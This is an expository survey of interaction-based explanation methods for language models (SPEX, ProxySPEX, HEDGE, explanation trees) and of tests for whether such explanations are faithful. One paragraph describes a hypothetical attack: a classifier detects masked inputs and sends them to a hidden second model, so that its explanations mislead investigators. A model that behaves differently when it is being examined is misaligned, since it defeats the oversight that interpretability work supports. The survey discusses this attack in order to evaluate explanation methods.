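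Lu and colleagues converted the pair scores into a ranking of single words and removed the top 20 per cent. With BERT on SST-2, the predicted class's probability fell by 19.3 points for the best version of ASIV, 10.6 for Archipelago, 9.3 for the Shapley interaction index and 6.5 for HEDGE. ASIV had no such advantage in *PE*, where the average falls on film reviews were 12.3 points for ASIV and 12.5 for HEDGE. Neither experiment tests the pair scores directly, because both remove words by their individual rank. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) instead uses asymmetric interactions to analyse errors in the Shapley values of single words.

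### The output as a sum of Fourier terms

Methods for longer inputs start by rewriting v(S) as a sum with one term for every set of features T:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

The term for T adds F(T) when S contains an even number of T's members and subtracts it when S contains an odd number. The coefficients come from the complete table of outputs:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. With all 2ⁿ terms, it reproduces any model's outputs exactly. It is useful because a few terms may account for most of the variation. For "not very good", the constant term is 0.15 and the others are:

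| Set T | F(T) | Share of the variation in v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1.150 | 55.0% |
| not, good | −0.975 | 39.5% |
| good | −0.225 | 2.1% |
| not, very | −0.200 | 1.7% |
| not, very, good | 0.175 | 1.3% |
| very | −0.100 | 0.4% |
| very, good | 0.025 | less than 0.1% |

Each share is the squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squares in the table. The R² of a shortened sum is the total of the shares it keeps. Keeping the constant and the terms for "not" and "not good" therefore gives an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.58 for the best list of single-word scores.

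The coefficients need to be converted into effects and interactions before a person reads them. "Not" has a positive coefficient although it lowers the output, because its term changes sign when the word is present. Multiplying the coefficient by −2 gives the word's average effect over all masks, which is −2.3. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives the pair's average interaction, which is −3.9 for "not" and "good".

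Harsanyi dividends are easier to interpret than Fourier coefficients but more sensitive to noise. The dividend of five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs produce an error about 5.7 times as large as the error in a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages over outputs instead. *SPEX* says an earlier search for large dividends failed in practice because of this sensitivity to noise.

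### Finding the large terms

*SPEX* (short for Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large. It searches for them with a technique from digital communications, treating the features in each large term as a message to recover from noisy signals.

Suppose first that only one term T matters. If we reverse feature i in every mask, keeping it where it was masked and masking it where it was kept, the term changes sign when i belongs to T and stays the same otherwise. Reversing each feature in turn would reveal all of T's members, but an input of 1,000 features would need 1,000 reversals. SPEX instead reverses carefully chosen combinations of features, and an error-correcting code identifies T from 55 reversals, even if noise has changed a few of the signs.

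Real models have many terms, so SPEX first separates them. It queries the model on 256 masks built from a random pattern, which sorts the Fourier terms into 256 sums. If few terms are large, many of these sums contain only one large term, and the sign changes identify it. SPEX then subtracts this term from the other sums that include it. This can leave another large term alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more. It uses three different random patterns to make each large term more likely to be alone in at least one sum.

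An input of 1,000 features requires 43,008 runs of the model, one for each combination of the three patterns, 256 masks and 56 versions of each mask (the original and 55 reversals). The number of runs grows slowly with input length, and inputs of 93 to 215 features require 31,488. The procedure is wasteful for short inputs, since its standard settings call for 16,128 runs on an input of 11 features, which has only 2,048 possible masks.

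The code also limits the size of the interactions SPEX can reliably recover. It is guaranteed to recover a term only if the number of features in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX therefore assumes that the important terms are few and small.

### How well the shortened sum predicts the model

The tests in *SPEX* used 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, and 100 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP questions require counting, sorting or adding facts from a passage. The table gives average R² on 10,000 random masks per example. LIME and SHAP score single features. Faith-Banzhaf fits scores to all groups of features up to a size limit, weighting every mask equally. The table shows its best result where the computation was feasible.

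| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
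| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

SPEX predicted the outputs better than LIME on every task and at every length. For the longest reviews, it used 82 terms on average, fewer than one for every twelve words. But it left nearly half of the variation in the outputs unexplained on long DROP passages, and an exhaustive search over small groups did better on short HotpotQA inputs. The assumption that a few small terms explain the output therefore fits the review classifier better than it fits the Llama model.

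An investigator can use the list to look for the cause of a wrong answer. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley" interacted with "pulling" and "lever" to favour the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.

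The Llama model was right only 11.8 per cent of the time. For this model, SPEX gave unfavourable scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever might cause strain. That sentence should make the right answer more likely, yet removing it raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent. This check is useful because it changes the model's input instead of relying on whether the explanation looks sensible.

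### Boosted trees as a cheaper stand-in

Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. Butler and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SPEX, reduced the number by fitting decision trees to the outputs. Their method, ProxySPEX, works as follows:

1. Mask random sets of features and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.
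3. Convert the fitted trees into Fourier terms, and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. Refit the coefficients of these terms to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions on outputs held back from the fit.

The conversion in the third step is exact. At a fork that tests whether feature i is present, let L(T) be a coefficient from the branch where i is absent and R(T) the matching one from the branch where it is present. The fork then produces two coefficients:

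F(T) = [L(T) + R(T)] / 2

F(T ∪ {i}) = [L(T) − R(T)] / 2

A decision tree that tests a, then b, then c can represent the model that outputs 6 only when all three are present. The last fork has outputs of 0 and 6, which give a constant of 3 and a coefficient of −3 for c. Each of the other two forks halves the size of the terms and doubles their number, which leaves eight terms of size 0.75, one for each subset of the three features. Decision trees therefore tend to produce a large term together with its subsets.

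The number of runs in the experiments was between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n. For 128 features this is 1,792 to 7,168 runs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its standard settings. The tests covered four tasks:

| Task | Features | Examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | Llama |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | Llama |
| Captioned pictures (MS-COCO) | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | CLIP-ViT-B/32 |

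The main text lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each task, but the appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO, a linear model that scores single features and sets many of the scores to zero. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks grew, while LASSO stopped. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs, but it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

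Since the explanation is a formula, an optimisation program can use it to find the features whose joint removal should change the output most. Butler and colleagues found that removing these features changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing the features that LASSO chose. This tests whether ProxySPEX identifies influential combinations, but it doesn't test every interaction on the list.

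### Training images and attention heads

The same method can explain how other parts affect a result, as long as an investigator can remove them. In the first of two case studies by Butler and colleagues, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. The value v(S) was how much higher a network trained only on the images in S scored the correct label for a test image than the next-best label. Each mask therefore required a separately trained network. Butler and colleagues reused the results of 300,000 such networks from earlier research, each trained on half of the images.

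Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to 60 test pictures. Some of the interactions it found were redundant, typically between training images that looked nearly the same. Others were synergistic, meaning that the images had more effect together than separately, in some cases because images of different classes helped to define the boundary between them. The researchers judged these results by eye, and they acknowledge that their rule for sorting interactions is imperfect, since one pair it classed as synergistic consisted of redundant bird pictures.

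The second case study used attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features. Butler and colleagues examined three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group, and switched off 5,000 random sets of heads per group. They defined v(S) as the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions.

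Pruning with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than pruning with LASSO at every level tested. It also beat the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. This experiment is stronger evidence than the image examples because it used held-out questions, but those questions all come from one subject, and a single question changes the accuracy by 0.9 points.

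### Heredity and the choice of variables

ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it relies on heredity, the assumption that a large interaction comes with interactions among its subsets. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from the review and captioning tasks. They ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, took the k largest Fourier terms and calculated three measures. Suppose the four largest terms are the constant, a, b and the pair {a, c}:

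| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subset rate | average share of a term's subsets with one feature fewer that are also on the list | 7/8 |
| Staircase rate | share of terms that can grow from the constant one feature at a time, with every step on the list | 1 |
| Strong hierarchy rate | share of terms whose subsets are all on the list | 3/4 |

The pair {a, c} lowers the first and third measures because c is missing from the list, but it satisfies the staircase measure because it can be formed by adding c to a.

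In the experiments, the direct subset rate stayed above 80 per cent and the staircase rate was close to 100 per cent. The strong hierarchy rate was lower and fell somewhat as the list grew longer. A direct subset rate of 80 per cent is weak evidence by itself, because single features satisfy the measure whenever the constant is on the list. A list of the constant, 79 single features and 20 pairs with no members among those features would also score 80 per cent. The high staircase rate rules this out, because a pair satisfies that measure only if at least one of its members is on the list. Butler and colleagues report these measurements for DistilBERT and CLIP, but not for the Llama models.

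Whether a model satisfies heredity also depends on how we write its interactions. Two small models of three features show this:

| Model | Harsanyi dividends | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only if a, b and c are all present | one, of size 6 | eight, each of size 0.75 |
| 1 if an even number of features is present, −1 if odd | eight, of sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 | one, of size 1 |

The two columns show the same models in different forms. The first model satisfies heredity in Fourier form but violates it in dividends, which use 0 for an absent feature and 1 for a present one. The second model, a parity, does the reverse.

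If a classifier responded to "take it easy" only as a complete phrase, its Fourier terms would still include "take it" and "it easy", although neither pair had any effect by itself. Heredity in Fourier form therefore doesn't show that every pair within a larger group interacts separately. An explanation tree could represent such a phrase exactly, so heredity in the measurements is weaker evidence against trees than it might appear.

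Parity is difficult for ProxySPEX because no single feature changes the average output. Decision trees are built one split at a time, and for parity no feature makes a better first split than any other. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random five-feature interactions and no smaller terms. SPEX can find larger terms without smaller ones. ProxySPEX makes the extra assumption of heredity so that it can use fewer runs.

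Double negatives resemble a two-word parity. *SPEX* uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which masking "never" turns a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one. If masking "fails" also did this, and masking both words restored the favourable verdict, the two words would have a strong interaction but no average effect of their own. A fitted tree could find the pair if random variation made it split on one of the words first, but nothing systematic would favour that split.

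### Lists compared with trees

The table compares the approaches for an input of 128 features, such as a long set of passages split into sentences. The numbers for the tree are based on the leave-one-out procedure of Ju and colleagues with stored outputs.

| Explanation | Overlapping groups | Runs of the model | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, neighbours only | no | about 500 | important groups are adjacent and nested |
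| Tree, any merge | no | about 16,000 | important groups are nested |
| SPEX | yes | 31,488 | few terms matter, and they are small |
| ProxySPEX | yes | 1,792–7,168 | few terms matter, and large ones come with their subsets |

Allowing overlap doesn't have to take more model runs. At this length, ProxySPEX uses fewer runs than a tree that can merge any features, though more than a tree that merges only neighbours. This comparison doesn't show which explanation is more faithful, because neither *SPEX* nor Butler and colleagues tested their methods against an explanation tree.

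A list of Fourier terms predicts v(S) for every mask, so an investigator can calculate R² and see when the list's assumptions have failed. However, R² mostly reflects heavily masked inputs. A random mask of a 500-word review almost always keeps between 215 and 285 words, so R² is weak evidence about what happens when someone removes only three or four. MAHE concentrates its samples near the original input, so it provides little evidence about heavily masked inputs.

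Trees remain easier to read, because about 200 overlapping terms are too many to take in at once and each depends on whether an even or odd number of its features is present. Both *SPEX* and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to interpret than single scores and need better displays. Converting the terms into Shapley values or interaction indices requires no further runs of the model, but these shorter summaries leave out some of the interactions.

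An investigator could also build a tree from ProxySPEX's predictions instead of querying the model for every merge. The tree would be as easy to read as any other, and the full list of interactions would show which strong ones it left out. Errors in the predictions would carry over into the tree, so the investigator would still need to run the original model on the groups the tree displays.

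## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation tree can be wrong in its word scores, its choice of groups or the scores of those groups. Most published tests check only the word scores, because researchers borrowed the tests from work on flat explanations. To test the groups, researchers need the model's outputs for feature combinations that the tree does not show, and they need to compare the tree with others built without using the model.

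### Deleting the top-scored words

The usual test is AOPC, which has this formula when it removes the top k per cent of the words:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [ p(x) − p(x without its top k% of words) ]

N is the number of texts, and p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the whole text. In their evaluation of HEDGE, Chen and colleagues deleted the words for this measure. They also reported a log-odds score, which pads the words instead:

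log-odds(r) = (1/N) Σ log [ p(x with its top r% of words padded) / p(x) ]

Lower values are better. Despite its name, the score compares probabilities, not odds. It gives more weight than AOPC to probabilities close to zero. If padding lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the fall is 0.8 and the natural logarithm of the ratio is −2.2. If the probability falls to 0.01 instead, the fall grows only to 0.89, but the logarithm roughly doubles, to −4.5.

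The table gives AOPC after deleting 20 per cent of the words. SST contains single sentences from film reviews and IMDB contains whole reviews.

| Method | LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.411 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.335 |
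| Contextual decomposition | 0.384 | – | 0.495 | – |

HEDGE had the best result in every column, and the log-odds scores showed the same pattern. But to compare it with methods that score single words, Chen and colleagues used only the single words at the bottom level of each tree. HEDGE scores a word by keeping it and padding everything else, so the score doesn't depend on where the algorithm cuts the text, and random cuts would have produced exactly the same numbers. The table is therefore evidence about HEDGE's formula for scoring words, not about how it groups them.

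LIME's very low scores on BERT are also a reason to be careful when comparing figures across papers. When Ju and colleagues tested their free-merging trees, LIME lowered BERT's probability on SST-2 by an average of 48 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues noticed that leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when they removed fewer words, and suspected that leave-one-out's way of picking words matched the test. The invented classifier illustrates how this can happen. Its output for "not very good" is −2, an unfavourable verdict, so a ranking scores best on the test if removing its top words raises the output most.

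| Ranking | Output after removing one word | Output after removing two |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: not, good, very | 3 | 0.2 |
| Each word kept alone: not, very, good | 3 | 2 |

No ranking can beat leave-one-out when the test removes one word, because leave-one-out ranks words by how much the output changes when each is removed alone. It does worse in this example when the test removes two words. It ranks "good" second because "good" supports the unfavourable verdict while "not" is present, but the test has already removed "not" when it removes "good".

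### Scattering the words of a phrase

Chen and colleagues' cohesion score measures the effect of scattering the words of a tree's top-scored phrase, averaged over 100 random versions of each sentence.

With the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, while ACD scored 0.015 and 0.038. The difference on SST is half a percentage point. HEDGE scored higher with BERT, at 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB, which Chen and colleagues attribute to BERT making more use of context.

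This test examines only one group per tree and doesn't control for length. Scattering an eight-word phrase disturbs a sentence more than scattering a two-word phrase, so a method that tends to pick long phrases has an advantage. Chen and colleagues mention elsewhere that the top phrases of both HEDGE and ACD can be very long. The scattered words also break up other phrases in the sentence, which lowers the probability for reasons unrelated to the chosen group. Scattering a random phrase of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from these effects.

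This test also depends on word order. If a classifier responded to "waste" and "good" appearing anywhere in the same review, the two words would interact strongly, but scattering them would not change the prediction. Masking is a better test than scattering for such a pair.

### When the test resembles the method

Ju, Zhang and colleagues made a general objection to deletion tests in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), two years before their paper on trees. A deletion test is itself a method of scoring features. If it deletes a single word, AOPC is that word's leave-one-out score. A high AOPC therefore shows that two scoring methods agree, not that either one matches the model.

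They demonstrated this on a BERT classifier for SST-2 with three methods: leave-one-out, HEDGE, and input marginalisation, which replaces a word with substitutes to which BERT assigns a high probability. They combined two measures with several ways of altering the text. AUC is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as the text is progressively altered. A lower AUC is better when the test alters the most important words first.

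| Measure | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deleting words (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| AUC, deleting words (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| AOPC, replacing words using BERT (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
| AUC, replacing words using BERT (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.702 | 0.617 |
| AUC, padding the least important words (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.984 | 0.874 |

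Leave-one-out, which deletes words, did best on both tests that delete words. Input marginalisation, which replaces words using BERT, did best on both tests that replace words the same way. HEDGE, which pads everything outside a group, came first only when the test padded the unimportant words and kept the important ones. A researcher could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing how the test alters the text.

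The experiment by Ju and colleagues shows that a win under one masking rule is not evidence of faithfulness in general. They conclude that nobody should use these tests to compare methods, which goes further than their results support. A deletion test correctly measures the effect of deleting words, which is what some users want to know. Changing the rule also did not make every ranking arbitrary, since HEDGE came last on all four tests that altered the important words.

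Chen and colleagues found that HEDGE scored higher than leave-one-out for BERT on SST, by 0.479 to 0.464, after deleting 20 per cent of the words. Ju and colleagues got the opposite result with the same measure, percentage, dataset and type of network, with leave-one-out ahead by 0.541 to 0.466. The order of the two methods thus depends on details of training or implementation, even when the masking rule stays the same.

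### Predicting the output on new masks

A direct test of the grouping is to use the tree to predict v(S) for masks that were not used to build it, then compare each prediction with the model's actual output. If the tree scores each group alone, the prediction is again the sum of the single-feature scores and the interactions that fall entirely within S. "Not very good" has three possible trees, and the table names each after the pair it joins first.

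| Words kept | True output | very + good | not + good | not + very |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| not, good | −1.5 | 1.7 | −1.5 | 1.7 |
| very, good | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **R² over all eight masks** | | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

All three trees are exact for the remaining five masks. The natural tree, which joins "very" and "good", is wrong by 3.2 on "not good", while the tree that joins "not" and "good" is wrong by 0.8 on "very good".

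This comparison tests the natural tree fairly but favours its rival. An algorithm that merges only neighbours never queries "not good", so that mask is a new input. An algorithm that can merge any two words has to query all three pairs before choosing one, so none of the masks in the table is new. A proper test has to exclude every input the algorithm used, including those for merges it rejected.

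Three words are also too few to test whether a displayed interaction holds in masks that the tree doesn't display. The only masks that keep both "very" and "good" are the pair itself and the whole phrase, and the tree already contains both. With four features a, b, c and d, a tree that joins a with b and c with d displays seven groups, which leaves eight non-empty masks to predict. Four of these keep three features. For instance, {a, b, c} tests whether the interaction between a and b is the same when c is present.

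For a real input, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose the masking rule and the output v before building the tree.
2. Build the tree and record every masked input that the algorithm queries.
3. Draw new masks at several rates, from masks that remove a few features to masks that remove most of them.
4. Run the model on these masks, predict each output from the tree, and compute R² separately for each rate.
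5. Do the same for a plain list of feature scores and for a set of random trees.

The range of masking rates matters because a node affects a prediction only when the mask keeps its whole group. If a mask keeps each word with a probability of 0.5, it keeps all of a ten-word group about once in 1,024 draws, so such masks test almost only the bottom of the tree. At a probability of 0.9, the mask keeps the whole group in 35 per cent of draws. If a tree instead scores groups by removing them, the predicted fall in the output is the sum of the masked words' removal scores plus the interactions at the nodes whose groups are entirely masked, so heavy masking tests the upper nodes.

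SPEX and ProxySPEX already use R² on random masks, so an investigator could compare a tree with their lists of interactions on the same inputs. The tree will usually predict less well, because the list has more terms and the method fits their coefficients to many outputs. The difference in R² would show how much accuracy the reader gives up for a simpler display.

Testing a tree's predictions on new masks cannot show whether masking itself changes how the model behaves. Ju and colleagues discuss an attack in which someone builds a classifier with a detector that recognises altered inputs and sends them to a second model, which plays no part in ordinary predictions. A tree could then predict every masked output correctly while describing only the second model. They reply that nobody has to treat a network as a black box, and that an investigator who looks at its structure would find the detector.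 Even an ordinary network, which has no such detector, can behave differently on heavily masked text than on real text. A high R² therefore supports a tree only for the kind of masked input that the investigator tested.

### Comparing with random trees

No single R² value separates good trees from bad ones, because every tree contains the single features and the whole input and so predicts some outputs correctly. A tree's R² should therefore be compared with that of random trees. The three possible trees for "not very good" have an average R² of 0.62. The natural tree is below this average, at 0.47. The tree that joins "not" and "very" is also below it, although ACD, HEDGE and interaction trees all choose that pair for this classifier's unfavourable verdict. With real inputs, an investigator would draw perhaps 100 random trees and see where the chosen tree ranks among them.

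The random trees should follow the same rules as the tree under test. If both merge only adjacent groups, the comparison shows whether the algorithm chose its merges well. If the random trees could join any words, a difference in results could also come from the adjacency rule. Both kinds of tree should also use the same scoring method, because otherwise a better scoring formula could be mistaken for a better grouping.

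This baseline takes little compute. A tree for a twenty-word sentence has 18 groups between the single words and the whole text, so scoring 100 random trees takes at most 1,800 model runs if each group needs one. Ju and colleagues used random merges the same way in their adjacency ablation.

If a tree beats random trees, the algorithm has found some of the model's structure. The tree may still leave out most of that structure, so R² should be reported alongside the comparison.

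### Planting the interactions

The tests so far compare an explanation with the model's outputs. Another approach is to check whether the method finds the interactions in a model where the investigator already knows them. Zhang and colleagues did this with artificial functions made of AND and OR operations. The investigator can be certain which interactions a hand-built function contains, but the function may behave unlike anything a network learns.

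In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema instead trained networks on small invented languages with known grammars. The task was to tell well-formed strings from strings with one wrong symbol. They used only networks that reached 100 per cent accuracy on training and test strings. Such a network must have learned the grammar or something equivalent, so symbols that depend on each other in the grammar should interact in the network. Jumelet explains in his thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, that such a task has fewer alternative solutions than one in natural language, and so gives stronger guarantees about what the network does.

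In one language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical, whatever follows them. The other language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, as in "([])". Jumelet and Zuidema measured how high each symbol's true partner ranked among that symbol's interactions. The average rank is 1 if the true partner always comes first and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The table shows results for LSTMs with different replacements for masked symbols. Transformers gave similar results.

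| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: samples from well-formed strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

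The Integrated Hessians method uses the network's second derivatives. Archipelago found the right pair in the first language when the replacements came from malformed strings, but it never did much better than chance on brackets.

The choice of replacement for a bracket made more difference than the choice among most of the methods. A vector of zeros never occurs in training, so even perfect accuracy doesn't determine how the network responds to it. Swapping a bracket for the other type keeps the input within the language's alphabet, and the resulting interactions reflect which brackets match. In "([])", changing one round bracket to a square one makes the string malformed, and changing its partner as well repairs it. If the classifier outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, and the other brackets stay unchanged, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matching pair and 1 −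 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for two brackets from different pairs.

This replacement rule relies on knowing the answer, and natural language has no obvious equivalent. A more general rule, which samples replacements that fit the remaining symbols, did almost as well on brackets, with a score of 0.99 for both Shapley methods. The language is small enough that the researchers could generate the possible strings and sample from them exactly, but for ordinary text they would need a language model.

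They then tried the methods on RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in a grammatical parse. The best score, 0.76, came from removing both words and using the padding token, and zeros also gave some of the highest scores. Sampling whole sets of replacement words, which had worked well on brackets, scored only 0.49 with the same method. Success in the artificial languages therefore didn't predict which combination would work on RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that the methods may fail to carry over, or RoBERTa may rely less on the parse than they expected. Because they didn't build the parse into RoBERTa, this experiment tests agreement with linguistics, not faithfulness.

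Jumelet and Zuidema scored pairs of features but built no trees. They left out the methods based on contextual decomposition because these only let neighbouring features interact. The bracket language would still suit a test of tree-building because its pairs nest. In "([])", a tree limited to adjacent groups can pair the square brackets but not the round ones, because the square ones sit between them. A tree with free merges can contain both pairs. Four symbols have 15 possible binary trees, and a given pair appears as a group in three of them, so a tree picked at random would contain a planted pair one time in five.

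### Tokens, pairs and spans

Tests on flat scores and interactions have mostly used different measures, so it is hard to know whether grouping improves an explanation. In *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) directly compared explanations that score single tokens (words or fragments of words), pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans. They explained BERT and BART, a transformer that both reads and generates text, on natural language inference and fact-checking. Each form of explanation had three versions, based on Shapley values, attention weights or gradients, which gave 12 comparisons across the models and tasks.

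The spans came from a clustering algorithm rather than from trees. The algorithm grouped tokens with strong pairwise scores, linking phrases in one text to phrases in the other. The comparison is therefore evidence about whether larger units help, but not about the effect of nesting.

To make the forms comparable, Sun and colleagues counted the tokens in the top-scored spans and limited the other two forms to the same number. They then measured comprehensiveness, which is how often the prediction changes when those tokens are removed, and sufficiency, which is how often it stays the same when the model receives only those tokens.

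| Test | Form with the best result in most comparisons |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | single tokens, 7 of 12 (pairs led in the other 5) |
| Sufficiency | spans, 7 of 12 (single tokens led in 3) |
| Helping another network predict the model's output | spans, 9 of 12 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that single tokens are the most faithful form, but this holds only for comprehensiveness. Spans contain filler words, which count towards the number of words a removal test can remove but don't affect the prediction. Filler words help when the model sees only the selected text, because they make it more like a normal sentence. Explanation trees that group adjacent words should show the same pattern, since a span often has to include filler to connect two important words.

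Randomly selected tokens also did surprisingly well. On the fact-checking data, spans and pairs had difficulty outperforming them on sufficiency. Gradient-based token pairs mostly did worse than random tokens on comprehensiveness.

For the last row of the table, Sun and colleagues trained a second network to predict the first one's output from the text with the explanation marked in it. Marking spans raised the second network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points over unmarked text. The marks therefore carry information about the prediction, but they may not identify the reasons for it, because a pattern of marks could reveal the predicted class just as Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation reveals mistakes.

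The networks in these experiments were small for 2024. Sun and colleagues name larger models that only generate text as work still to do.

### Agreement with human labels

Spans and pairs matched the words marked by human annotators better than single tokens did, and single tokens often matched them less well than a random selection. Sun and colleagues treat this agreement as a measure of plausibility and note a trade-off between plausibility and comprehensiveness.

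Jin and colleagues used human labels to rank explanation methods, including hierarchical ones. In SST-2, people rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's parse. The correlation between these ratings and the phrase scores for BERT was 0.66 for SOC, 0.60 for SCD, 0.37 for ACD's scoring rules and 0.31 for the original contextual decomposition. For single words, they used the coefficients of a simple linear classifier in place of ratings. Both standards describe what a word or phrase usually conveys. SOC and SCD average over many contexts, so they measure something closer to this usual meaning than methods that score a phrase in one sentence. The higher correlations confirm that SOC and SCD work as designed, but not that other methods misrepresent what BERT did with a particular sentence.

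Human labels fail as a standard whenever a network reaches its answer in a way that people wouldn't. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts, and it answered 65.7 per cent correctly. When they deleted the questions, BERT kept its original answer 64.0 per cent of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A human annotator would mark the question as essential, because a person could hardly answer without it. But for many of BERT's answers, a faithful explanation would give the question little weight.

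### Stability under small changes

Singh and colleagues found that adversarial attacks changed ACD's trees much less when contextual decomposition scored the groups than when occlusion did. But a method can be stable without depending on the network. For example, a method that always added pixels from left to right would produce the same order before and after every attack.

Other researchers test a method by changing a few words of a text without changing its meaning or the model's prediction. If the explanation changes, they call the method unreliable. Ju and colleagues object that the model may have reached the same prediction in a different way. To show this, they trained a network that first selects some of the words (20 per cent for film reviews) and then classifies the text from those words alone, so they could see what evidence it used.

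They replaced about 10 per cent of the words in each review with words of similar meaning. Among the versions that left the prediction unchanged, they searched for the one with the least overlap between the old and new selections. The overlap averaged 0.32, where 1 means identical selections. In 31.8 per cent of reviews the two selections had no word in common, so any faithful explanation of those reviews would have to change completely. When they replaced 20 per cent of the words, that share rose to 50.5 per cent.

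These figures come from a deliberate search for bad cases, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect. They do show that an explanation's stability isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful. Ju and colleagues suggest testing on networks trained to resist such changes and leaving out low-confidence predictions. An investigator could also check how well the tree for each text, original and altered, predicts the model's outputs on new masks of that text. If the trees differ but both predict well, the model's behaviour has changed. If one predicts badly, the explanation is at fault.

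### Studies with people

Testing whether an explanation helps people is separate from testing whether it is faithful, and it requires human participants. Besides collecting trust rankings, Singh and colleagues asked the eleven graduate students in their study, all of whom had taken a machine learning class, to pick the more accurate of two networks from explanations of their predictions. Both tasks compared ACD with contextual decomposition without a tree, occlusion, and integrated gradients, which scores single features using the network's derivatives.

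The weaker network was a copy of the stronger one with some weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8 to 79.8 per cent. Each question used two examples, and each network was right on one of them, so students couldn't simply choose the network that gave the correct answer.

| Dataset | Picking the better network | Ranking by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | ACD significantly better than occlusion and integrated gradients, but not than contextual decomposition | ACD significantly above all three |
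| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | similar results for all methods | ACD significantly above occlusion only |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | only ACD beat guessing, but its lead was not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15) | ACD significantly above all three |

The comparison with contextual decomposition is the most informative, because both displays use the same scores and only one has a tree. In the task that measured a skill, adding the tree gave no significant advantage on any dataset. Its significant advantage was in the trust rankings, where students ranked four explanations of the same prediction by how much each made them trust the network. All of those predictions were correct, so the rankings don't show whether students would have trusted the network less when it was wrong, which is what would make the trust useful.

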